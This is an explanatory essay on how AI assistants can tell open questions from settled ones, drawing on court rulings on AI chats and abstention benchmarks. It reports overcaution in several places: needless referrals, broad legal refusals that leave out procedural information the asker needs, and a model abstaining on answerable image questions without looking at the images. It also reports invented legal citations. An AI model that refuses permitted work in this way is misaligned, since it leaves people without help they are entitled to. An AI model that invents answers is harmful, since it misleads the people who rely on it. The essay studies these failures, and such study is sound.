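# How AI assistants should represent questions that no authority has yet resolved

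## What it means that nobody knows yet

Most questions people ask an AI assistant have an established answer, but some do not, because no court has ruled, no regulator has written a rule, or nobody has run the study. An open question is a well-formed question that, at a stated date, no competent authority or body of evidence has settled. A settled question has an established answer, whether or not a given AI model can produce it. So when an assistant has no answer to give, either the question is open or it is settled and the assistant cannot produce the answer.

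For example, a business owner in a lawsuit may want to paste her lawyer's advice into an AI tool, under a contract that forbids the provider to train on the text or share it. She needs to know whether she would lose attorney–client privilege, the rule that lets her keep confidential communications with her lawyer from the other side. The federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) addressed consumer use in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, holding that a fraud defendant waived any privilege in what he typed into Anthropic's assistant Claude, whose privacy policy allowed the company to disclose it. But "no court has yet ruled on that distinction" between consumer and business use, according to Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations*, a law firm's note on a later Texas decision.

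A compliance officer might ask which records of her company's AI use would satisfy the US Justice Department. The Attorney General's memorandum of December 3, 2026 directs federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people asked its AI systems to do and what the systems did. But Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memorandum creates no new legal obligation and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. It therefore gives her no list to check against, though other laws may require particular records.

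One example from science is the question of whether showing a language model a few of a person's past choices about sharing private details helps it predict what that person will disclose in a conversation. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took this question from a paper newly accepted at a 2026 conference. Before that paper appeared, a researcher with the same idea would have found no study that answered it.

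An assistant could reply "I don't know" or "nobody knows yet" to each of these three people. The first reply implies that somebody does know, so the sensible next step is to check the literature or ask a lawyer or the department. After the second, the sensible step is to plan for either outcome. The business owner can keep the advice out of the tool until a court rules, or have her lawyer direct the work. The compliance officer can keep more than she may turn out to need, and write down her reasons for whatever she discards. The researcher can run the study and design it so that a negative result is also useful. An expert may still be useful. A lawyer cannot supply a ruling that no court has made, but can estimate the odds and reduce the client's exposure.

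### Four cases

Whether a question has been resolved is separate from whether the model is right about that, so there are four possible cases.

| | The model knows how the matter stands | The model does not know how the matter stands |
|---|---|---|
| Settled question | Should give the answer. Typical error: a needless referral, which costs the asker time and money | Should answer "I don't know" and point to where the answer is. Typical errors: an invented answer, or a false claim that the matter is open, which ends the asker's search |
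| Open question | Should answer "nobody knows yet", with a date and the state of opinion. Typical errors: one side's view given as the answer, or a referral to an expert for an answer no expert has | Should answer "I don't know whether anyone has settled this", and then check. Typical error: an invented answer to a question that has none |

The grid resembles the one that Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US Secretary of Defense. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) use his version in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, crossing what people are aware of with what they understand. They study the "known unknowns", such as how many planets the universe holds. Rumsfeld's grid describes one knower, but an assistant needs a grid that covers both itself and everybody else.

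A scheme that leaves out the second knower has trouble classifying questions nobody has answered yet. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) asks models to sort their uncertainty into two kinds. One label is for questions that have a single correct answer in principle, but which the model cannot confidently give. The other is for questions that all the world's current knowledge could not resolve because the wording is underspecified or ambiguous. The researcher's question about privacy decisions fits neither label well. Its wording is clear enough and it has an answer in principle, so a model following the instructions would probably attribute the uncertainty to its own ignorance, just as it would for a fact it had merely failed to learn.

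The best-known harm is the invented answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers filed non-existent decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had generated, and the court sanctioned them. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call this the simplest failure in legal AI and list others that are harder to catch, including confident advice where legal authority is missing or conflicting. In *Heppner*, for example, the defendant wrote up his defence strategy with Claude in 2025, when no court had addressed whether such exchanges were privileged, and agents later seized about 31 documents recording them. An assistant that assured him the exchanges were privileged would have been making that up. A confident "no" would also have had no ruling to support it, even though Judge Rakoff later decided that they were not privileged.

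Falsely claiming that a question is open can do just as much damage. Taranukhin and Shwartz discuss the deadline for appealing a federal civil judgment, which is 30 days between private parties and 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. Suppose an assistant has learned both numbers but not when each applies, and tells someone who lost to a private company that sources disagree about the deadline. If that person then files on day 45, the appeal would ordinarily be too late.

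Needless referral can deprive people of information they need, though it seems less harmful than the other errors and is the easiest to defend as caution. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 short answers to six legal prompts, including some broad refusals, and checked each claim against the law. The refusals contained no unsupported claims, but they left out procedural information that the rules plainly supported and the asker needed. The exercise shows that a scorer can detect this error, but with only six prompts and hand-written answers, it cannot show how often real systems make it.

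Some answers blur the cases. When asked whether anyone had studied the privacy question above, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol replied, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When Zyskind asked the same model for a bare yes or no on the same papers, it answered no and put the probability of a prior study at 30%. Going by that separate judgement, the model should have answered "nobody knows yet". A researcher who read only the first reply might well have dropped the project.

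### How a question closes

The definition of an open question includes a date because open questions can be resolved later, and this happens differently in law than in the sciences.

A court or agency closes a question by deciding it. Rakoff wrote that his ruling appeared to answer "a question of first impression nationwide", and answered it in the same paragraph: no. Nobody had discovered a new fact about chatbots that week. A person with the power to decide had used it. (Whether the law already contained the answer before he ruled is an old dispute among legal philosophers.)

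That power is limited by place and rank. Lawyers call a statute, rule or decision controlling authority if it binds the court or agency that would decide the question, and most decisions bind few of them. Heppner's lawyers relied on a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in the same New York district, but Rakoff disagreed with it and said it was "not binding on this Court". Other judges soon treated his own ruling as non-binding too. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a law firm's survey from about mid-2026, counts at least eight opinions in roughly four months. One federal court protected the AI chats of a man representing himself, and distinguished Heppner's case because Heppner had counsel. A Texas court disagreed with Rakoff outright. Another judge adopted the more protective view "at this time and for this case only". No appeals court had reviewed any of these decisions,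 and none of them bound anyone outside the court that issued it. Rakoff's ruling therefore settled the question for Heppner but for almost no one else. This is unsettled law as Taranukhin and Shwartz define it, meaning that reasonable authorities conflict or no controlling authority resolves the point.

An appeals court can settle a question for several jurisdictions at once. In September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train an AI search tool. The court rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. This was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, and it binds the federal trial courts of Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania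 and the US Virgin Islands. Even in those courts, a dispute over a chatbot that writes text may come out differently, because the judges specified that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, reports that the court declined to rehear the case on December 2 and that Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court. If the justices refuse, the ruling will be final between Ross and Westlaw's owner, but courts in the rest of the country will still be free to disagree. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, was therefore right to describe the general question as unsettled in November, more than a month after the Third Circuit had ruled.

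Scientists settle questions with evidence, and mathematicians settle them with proof. Officials can set an appeal deadline at 60 days by writing it into a rule, but they can't settle the number of planets in the universe that way. They often have to license a drug or ban a chemical before there is enough evidence to answer the scientific question. Their decision then determines what people may lawfully do, but the scientific question remains open.

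A court ruling has a date and a territory, so two courts can give opposite answers, each valid in its own jurisdiction, whereas a finding about chemistry is either right in both places or wrong in both. Unlike a badly supported finding, a badly reasoned ruling is binding until a higher court or a legislature removes it. A sound proof settles a mathematical question permanently, but empirical questions are usually settled gradually, as other groups repeat the work, and a single accepted paper may settle only a narrow version of the question. Even the claim that a scientific question was open needs evidence. Zyskind relied on peer reviewers, who had accepted the papers as new, but reviewers can overlook an earlier study.

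### Questions that only look open

Open questions are one of several kinds that leave an assistant without a definite answer. Researchers call a question answerable if, as asked, it has a single answer that can be given, and they have built datasets of unanswerable questions. Four other kinds are easy to mistake for open questions. The quoted examples come from Amayuelas and colleagues.

- An underspecified question would have an answer if the asker supplied a missing detail: "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" depends on the watermelon, and an appeal deadline on who the opponent was.
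- A question with a false premise assumes something untrue, as in "Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected?"
- In a clash of values, people who agree on all the facts still disagree about what matters most, so further evidence would not end the argument.
- Some future events defy prediction by anyone, such as which stock will perform best over the next ten years.

Each kind of question calls for its own reply: a request for the missing detail, a correction, an account of the competing values, or a forecast with odds. Models often skip the request. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that models in dialogue answer before the user has said enough. Grammar also doesn't reliably show which questions are unpredictable. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) includes a test built to catch models that rely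 on the future tense to identify them. In that paper, a model can work out by arithmetic whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, but it can't know the result of a die that someone has already rolled and covered.

### How a model comes to write "I don't know"

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers turn this general predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. The assistant produces the words "I don't know" by the same process as the words "sixty days", without first checking a list of unresolved questions.

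Without that further training, a model's expressions of doubt can have very little to do with what it has learned. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes small models in Classical Chinese, English and Japanese that had only learned to predict text. None expressed significantly more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, although an internal measure showed that the unfamiliar material was harder for them to predict. The Chinese model often professed ignorance on topics that were common in its training data, because courtiers in its source texts did so out of politeness. The models were small and the lists of questions short (30 in English, ten in Japanese), so the result is about raw text prediction and doesn't show how current assistants behave. Current assistants do much better when asked directly whether a question has been studied. Zyskind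 had OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra judge 40 open research questions, and it correctly called 98% of them unstudied. A model that always answered "unstudied" would have scored 100% on that set, but the six systems in the experiment still scored 89 to 99% on a mixture of studied and open questions, with both groups weighted equally.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 and no access to a search engine would report that no court had ruled on whether AI chats are privileged. That was true when its data ended, but a court ruled on the question on February 10.

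Abstention is any response that withholds a definite answer, from a bare "I don't know" to a partial answer with reasons. Some authors use the word more narrowly. Taranukhin and Shwartz, for example, treat abstaining as one of six things a legal answer can do. The other five are answering, narrowing the claim, asking for facts, warning, and correcting a false premise. They point out that a good answer often does several of these at once.

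A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. Its confidence on an open question can't be scored until the question is resolved. Calibration also doesn't distinguish between what the model doesn't know and what nobody knows. A model might give even odds that an appeal deadline is 60 days because it has half learned the rule, and even odds that a court would uphold the business owner's privilege because no court has ruled. Both figures could be perfectly calibrated, but someone asking about the deadline can look it up in a minute, while someone asking about the privilege may wait years for a decision.

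## Recognising an open question among its lookalikes

Researchers first collected unanswerable questions to test whether reading software could notice when a passage did not contain the answer. In SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2018, each question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia. For more than 50,000 of them, paid writers read the paragraph and made up a relevant-sounding question that it doesn't answer. "Unanswerable" here means only that the answer isn't in that paragraph. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that extra information could make such a question answerable. Many of these questions presumably have settled answers in other sources.

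To build the SelfAware dataset, Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 seemingly unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each question independently, and the team kept the 1,032 that all three called unanswerable. At least one annotator disagreed about each of the others, nearly two-thirds of the total, so sounding unanswerable is weak evidence that a question is. The team then added 2,337 answerable questions on similar subjects from existing datasets, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by calling every question unanswerable.

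Only part of SelfAware consists of open questions. The team sorted a random 100 of its unanswerable questions and found that 25 lacked a scientific consensus, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Another 27 depended on personal taste, 23 were philosophical and 15 invited speculation about the future. The last ten were underspecified arithmetic problems. In one, John spends "3 or 5 dollar a week", and anyone could work out how long his earnings will last once the amount is specified.

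Amayuelas and colleagues built their larger dataset, Known-Unknown Questions, by first deriving six categories from an initial batch of questions. They then gave crowd workers a category with examples and asked them to write a question that fit it and explain why nobody could answer it. At least two of three workers had to confirm the category and the reason. The team matched the resulting 3,437 unknown questions with 3,447 similar answerable ones, for a total of 6,884. The unknown questions cover controversial matters (676), the future (659), ambiguous wording (577), counterfactuals (568), false assumptions (520) and unsolved problems (437). Only the unsolved problems are clearly open questions, and they make up 6% of the dataset.

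Both teams scored replies automatically by checking whether any part closely resembled a stock expression of doubt. On a sample of 100 SelfAware questions, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 75%, against 85% for two human volunteers. (F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model catches with the share of its doubts that are justified.) This method gives the same credit for "I don't know" as for "nobody knows". Amayuelas and colleagues used the workers' written reasons, which did contain that distinction, to fine-tune models.

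### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought these collections and many others together. They shortlisted 82 datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting the background from maths and science problems. The resulting 20 datasets hold more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. The team grouped them by the reason a model should abstain:

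- **Answer unknown:** nobody has a documented, commonly agreed answer, and further details would not supply one.
- **False premise:** the question rests on something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on the person's views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the material that comes with the question lacks a key fact.
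- **Underspecified intent:** the question itself leaves unclear what the asker wants.

Open questions belong in the first group, together with events that nobody can predict. The stale group holds settled questions. For example, the team marked questions from a regularly updated set as unanswerable if their answers had changed between October and December 2024, after the models' training data ended, even though anyone with a newspaper could have answered them.

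One of the 20 sources is CoCoNot (Brahman et al., 2024), a set of about 1,000 mostly machine-written prompts that a model should not simply comply with. Kirichenko and colleagues left out the dangerous requests, because refusing to help with a crime has nothing to do with uncertainty. They kept parts such as those on unknowns, false presumptions and subjective matters.

They evaluated 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama. Another model classified each reply as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy against human labels. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on a set of known unknowns from BIG-Bench, an older test suite, and close to zero on MediQ, a medical set from which the team had removed all patient information. Models did poorly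 in every scenario except the one for questions with unknown answers.

Bigger models did little better. Average recall was almost the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help either. More accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing information, but less often on the stale questions.

The most cited result concerns reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem in writing and reaching the right answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on maths and science, where the training had made answers more accurate. Letting the models reason for longer raised accuracy further, but left abstention unchanged or reduced it. The written reasoning often contained doubts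 that the final answer left out. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) offers the plausible explanation that if training rewards only correct answers, and never declining, a model does better by always answering.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, but later work supports it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of open models, using questions from AbstentionBench and a set of school maths problems with a number removed. As a group, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, whereas every reasoning model was better at answering. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a companion experiment, even though the prompt warned the models that information might be missing. These models had at most 32 billion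 parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

A perfect score on AbstentionBench wouldn't show that a model can recognise an open question. The judging model is instructed to treat "I don't know" and "the answer is unknown" as equally good replies. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. A model that answered every hard question with just "I don't know" would pass the unanswerable half without distinguishing one kind of unanswerable question from another.

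### Recognition, memory or habit

The near-perfect score on known unknowns covers very few questions. Yin and colleagues describe the BIG-Bench set as 23 pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, so a model has to abstain only 23 times. They also report that earlier models barely beat random guessing on it. Models may have become better at recognising unknowns since then, but the questions have also been public for years, and Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that test questions may have leaked into training data. In the one case they know of, the developers of the Tülu models trained them on part of CoCoNot.

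A model might do well on such questions without any leak. People who write about extraterrestrial life usually say that nobody knows whether it exists, so a program that predicts text can reproduce that admission. The datasets lean towards this kind of question because crowd workers can only offer a question as unsolved if they already know that it is. This is how a dataset ends up with "Is there a physics theory that can explain everything?" By contrast, a crowd worker is unlikely to know that no court has ruled on privilege under a business AI contract. None of the 20 datasets in AbstentionBench is about law.

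The failures in the other scenarios don't prove that the success came from memory, since noticing that a patient's history is missing is a different skill. A test on obscure open questions would help. Zyskind's 40 research questions are close to such a test, because they come from papers that appeared after the models were trained, so no model could have learned them as famous mysteries. GPT-6-Astra's 98% on that set is therefore hard to attribute to stock examples, though the model had search results and all the questions came from one field.

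Mathematics could supply many more open questions. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) assembled 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences to test whether models could settle them. Most had probably received little attention, and models settled 147 with a budget of $50 per attempt. Anyone reusing the set to test whether assistants recognise open questions would first have to relabel those 147 as settled. An assistant with time and tools may do better to attempt an obscure conjecture than to report that it is open.

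High recall can also come from a habit of abstaining. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight recent models with 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had an option to abstain and appeared in two versions, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer in its place. With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a model that has never learned the finding is right to abstain both times. But it does show that the abstention rate alone is weak evidence of whether a model has noticed a problem with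 the question.

Some current models do much better when they can inspect the evidence. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents use decades of satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. Twelve of the questions lack sufficient evidence, and each model tried them three times. Other questions require the agent to recognise something in the images or compute a figure from data, and abstaining on these counts as an error.

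| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (of 36 runs) | Abstained on answerable recognition questions | Abstained on answerable computation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top four models have similar results in the first column, but they differ in how often they abstained when an answer was available. Opus 5.5 and Sol seldom did, whereas Astra gave up on more than a third of the recognition questions, mostly without viewing an image. Only 12 questions lacked evidence, so the small differences in the first column mean little, but the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and the rest is too large to dismiss. These questions are about a fixed archive of images, however, and saying that the archive doesn't contain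 the answer is a weaker claim than saying that nobody knows it.

### Testing a question for missing details

An underspecified question is perhaps the easiest lookalike to test for, because its answer changes with the missing detail. In the usual test, a model generates several more specific readings of the question and answers each one, then a program compares the answers. If they differ, the original question was ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?", which could mean the American series or the British one.

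The comparison uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. It is 0 bits when every answer is the same and 1 bit when the answers split evenly between two possibilities. The ambiguity score is

entropy of all the answers together − average entropy of the answers within each reading.

Suppose the two readings are equally likely, and the model always gives 2013 for the American series and 2003 for the British one. The pooled answers split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit. The answers within each reading never vary, so their entropy is 0 and the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose the model is asked a yes-or-no question that no court has decided, and it answers yes and no equally often whichever state the asker names. The entropy is 1 bit both for the pooled answers and within each reading, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The total uncertainty is the same in both cases, but naming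 the state doesn't reduce it in the second.

Nahum and colleagues show that a model's answers can hide ambiguity or suggest it where there is none. A model that knows only the American series may answer 2013 for both readings. It may also give different answers to two wordings of the same reading. Their alternative generates the readings without answering them, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how many distinct meanings remain and how evenly the readings are spread across them.

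Across three benchmarks, this raised the average detection score from 60.85 to 63.34 while generating between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text. The score is the percentage chance that the method ranks a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, so guessing would score 50. Despite the slight improvement, neither version is good enough to rely on. Leaving out the answers also makes the method less useful for finding open questions, because knowing that a question has four readings doesn't show whether any of them has an answer.

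A tenant's question shows how the steps work in law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes a test prompt in which a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heat asks for the deadline without saying where she lives. An assistant that searched for the deadline would probably find several and might conclude that the law is unsettled.

The assistant should first write out fuller versions of her question. The sample answer in that paper says the deadline depends on "your jurisdiction, lease, notice date, and forum." One version might concern a tenant in city A who gave written notice yesterday, and another the same tenant in city B. The assistant should then look up each version. Suppose city A's housing code gives the landlord 24 hours and city B's gives him 14 days. The answers differ, so the assistant should ask where she lives. The conflicting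 deadlines in the search results were all correct, but for different cities. Each comes straight from a rule in force, so no version of the question is open.

The case of the business owner who wants to put her lawyer's advice into an AI tool is different. The assistant can know her state, the terms of her contract and the kind of lawsuit, and still find no ruling that decides the matter. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' definition of unknown answers, under which further details would not help. Some questions are both underspecified and open. If city A has a clear rule on withholding rent over a broken boiler, but the courts in city B disagree with each other about it, the assistant has to learn which city the tenant lives in before it can say whether the question is settled.

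The test can fail on the tenant's question as it does on *The Office*. A model that has learned only one city's rule may give 24 hours for every city. Its answers then agree, so it confidently gives the tenant a deadline that may be wrong for her.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured which country's rules models use when a prompt names no country. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 short prompts such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and in Chinese. When they instructed the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese prompts used China's. All seven models leaned the same way. Without that instruction, many replies compared countries or stayed general, and only 29% of the American models' replies to English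 prompts used US rules. The prompts were bare topics rather than real requests for help, so these percentages may not match everyday use. Still, a Chinese speaker renting in Chicago has good reason to name the city, since the model might otherwise answer with China's rules.

Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask for the location or say at the start which place its answer covers. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that has users select their location first, then asks about any missing key facts.

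### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Most assistants have no such compulsory first step, and they rarely ask clarifying questions unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they just had to answer, none asked the user a clarifying question more than about 5% of the time. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages, which is worrying for assistants that search before they answer.

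The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would have flagged 100% of the ambiguous ones. The models were old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found the same pattern inside single replies. They had another model read the written reasoning and mark whether it recognised that information was missing. After some training on incomplete problems, one version of the open model Qwen3 recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. In the remaining cases, it typically filled the gap with an assumption and continued. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models needed at most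 about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information. Most of the later reasoning was unnecessary and may have led the model to answer.

Newer models have trouble with this in legal advice too. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote two consultations for each of 432 real Chinese civil judgments, one complete and one without facts that decided the case. In a pilot with three models, only 4.2 to 7.3% of replies to the incomplete consultations explicitly mentioned that crucial information was missing, while 34 to 41% went straight to predicting the verdict.

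The main experiment used a prompt with instructions to ask for more facts when needed. Claude Opus 5 best distinguished complete consultations from incomplete ones, with an average F1 of 0.72 across the two kinds, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.71. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Instructing models to ask therefore doesn't solve the problem, because they often misjudge whether they need to. The people who most need the questions are also the most likely to leave out key details. In a small writing exercise, students without legal training included 68% of the key details of a case, compared with 87% for law students.

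A model might notice when a question leaves out a fact it needs. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) also tested questions that seem complete but don't contain enough information to settle the answer. In one example, a model received a person's ranking of single items and had to choose which of two bundles she would prefer. If one bundle holds her first and last choices and the other holds her second and third, the ranking doesn't determine which she would prefer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model nearly always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle held nothing else and the other held 20 items. Their answers seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

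Across the study, the models did far worse on undetermined questions than on matched determined ones. The difference was smallest when an item was missing from a list, and largest when nothing was missing and the model had to work out that no answer followed. Open legal questions are usually of this harder kind. The business owner's question is complete, and an assistant can find out that it is open only by checking the authorities and finding that none decides it.

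Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a choice helped on some tasks. On one of them, it also led Claude to pick that option when the answer followed from the information given.

### Answering a different question

*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures to abstain are good answers to a question the user didn't ask. The model may reinterpret an unanswerable question as one it can answer, for instance by taking a false premise as true or by treating a question about personal taste as one about public opinion.

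To catch this, their method has the model write out its reasoning. The model then sees only that reasoning and reconstructs the question it most likely addresses. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original question, and the system abstains if at least two show too large a difference. The team tested the method with four open models on nine datasets, and it did better than five other ways of deciding when to abstain in 33 of the 36 combinations. Six of the nine datasets contain only questions with known answers, where abstaining is right if the model would otherwise be wrong, so most of the evidence concerns the model's own ignorance.

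Open questions seem especially prone to this kind of substitution because a closely related question has often been settled. An assistant asked about privilege under a business contract might reason at length about *Heppner* and consumer privacy policies and conclude that the owner would lose her privilege. Someone who saw only that reasoning would guess that the question was about a consumer account, and the mismatch with the actual question would expose the error. But if the assistant had reasoned about business contracts throughout and made up a ruling on them, the guess would match the actual question, and the comparison would not reveal the invented ruling.

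## Telling the model's ignorance from everyone's

An assistant can have every detail it needs and still be unsure of the answer. It then has to work out whether anyone else knows. Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into two kinds, a distinction that seems suited to this task. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or variety in the thing itself. For example, no amount of data about a fair coin will let anyone predict how it will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it.

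To measure the two kinds, researchers put the same question to several models that fit the training data about equally well. They then separate how unsure each model is from how much the models disagree. The standard formula, as given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), has the same form as the ambiguity score for *The Office*, with models in place of readings:

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy of each model's answers + mutual information between answer and model

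In symbols, x is the question, y the answer, θ a model's parameters, and E an average over the models:

H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

Mutual information is how much you learn about the answer by finding out which model gave it. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. In the formula, the average entropy counts as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

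Here is how it works for a yes-or-no question and two groups of four models:

| Group | Total entropy | Average entropy of each model (aleatoric) | Disagreement between models (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four say 50% yes, 50% no | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two are certain of yes, two are certain of no | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both groups have a pooled answer of 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in each. Learning which model is speaking removes none of that uncertainty in the group that agrees on 50/50 and all of it in the divided group.

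The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different actions. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user to clarify, while epistemic uncertainty about a fact is a reason to search or to hand the question to someone else.

### Where open questions end up

Suppose we ask the four models whether the business owner would lose attorney–client privilege. No court has ruled, and all four were trained on much the same commentary, so each gives a probability of 50%. The formula then counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, as it would for a coin toss, even though one judge's opinion could remove most of it.

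Bigger models wouldn't expose the mistake. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) repeats the usual assumption that larger models have less epistemic uncertainty, but that neither size nor training reduces aleatoric uncertainty. It also treats unanswerable questions as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. A question that no court has decided fits this description for a while, because a larger model trained on the same commentary will be just as unsure.

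"Irreducible" uncertainty is irreducible only with the information at hand. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the general point that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty moves when a model receives different inputs. A machine that sorts apples from pears by weight alone will misclassify some of them, and more weighing won't help. If it can also measure shape, it may be able to tell them all apart. In the business owner's case, the missing input is a ruling that does not exist, so nobody can supply it.

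Two models might instead put the probability that she keeps the privilege at 100%, and the other two at 0%. The formula then treats the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, which suggests searching for an answer, but a search finds no ruling. The formula can therefore put the same open question in either row of the table, depending on how extreme the models' probabilities are. It can also put a settled question in the wrong row. If all four models have partly learned an appeal deadline and each gives 50/50 odds, the formula classes their shared ignorance as chance, even though the rules state the deadline.

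Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that part of this problem has no technical fix. They compare a model's answer probabilities with the true distribution of answers:

total uncertainty = entropy of the true distribution + distance from the true distribution to the model's

The entropy of the truth is the aleatoric part, and the distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. If a model gives 50/50 odds on a fair coin, the truth is also 50/50, so the distance is 0 and no better prediction is possible. If it gives the same 50/50 odds on a question about a deadline, and the true answer is a definite yes, the distance is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

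This generalises to any number of options. A model must give at least one of K options a probability of 1/K or less, and if that option is the true one, the distance is at least log K. But the truth could also match the model's probabilities exactly, which makes the distance zero. So unless something else is known about the question, no calculation from the model's answer probabilities can show how much the model is missing. If every question has exactly one right answer, a wide spread of answers does imply ignorance, which explains why methods that use only these probabilities do well on trivia.

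The proof doesn't rule out using other evidence, such as search results. It also doesn't address the main difficulty with open questions, which is telling a model's ignorance from everyone's. The universe holds a definite number of planets, so on Tomov and colleagues' definition a model's uncertainty about that number is entirely epistemic. This is correct, but it is equally true of every astronomer's uncertainty. Both formulas compare models with the world or with each other, and neither has a term for what people know, so neither can show that nobody knows the answer yet.

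### How the measures perform

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information for models as large as language models. Training many copies of one costs too much, so researchers use substitutes.

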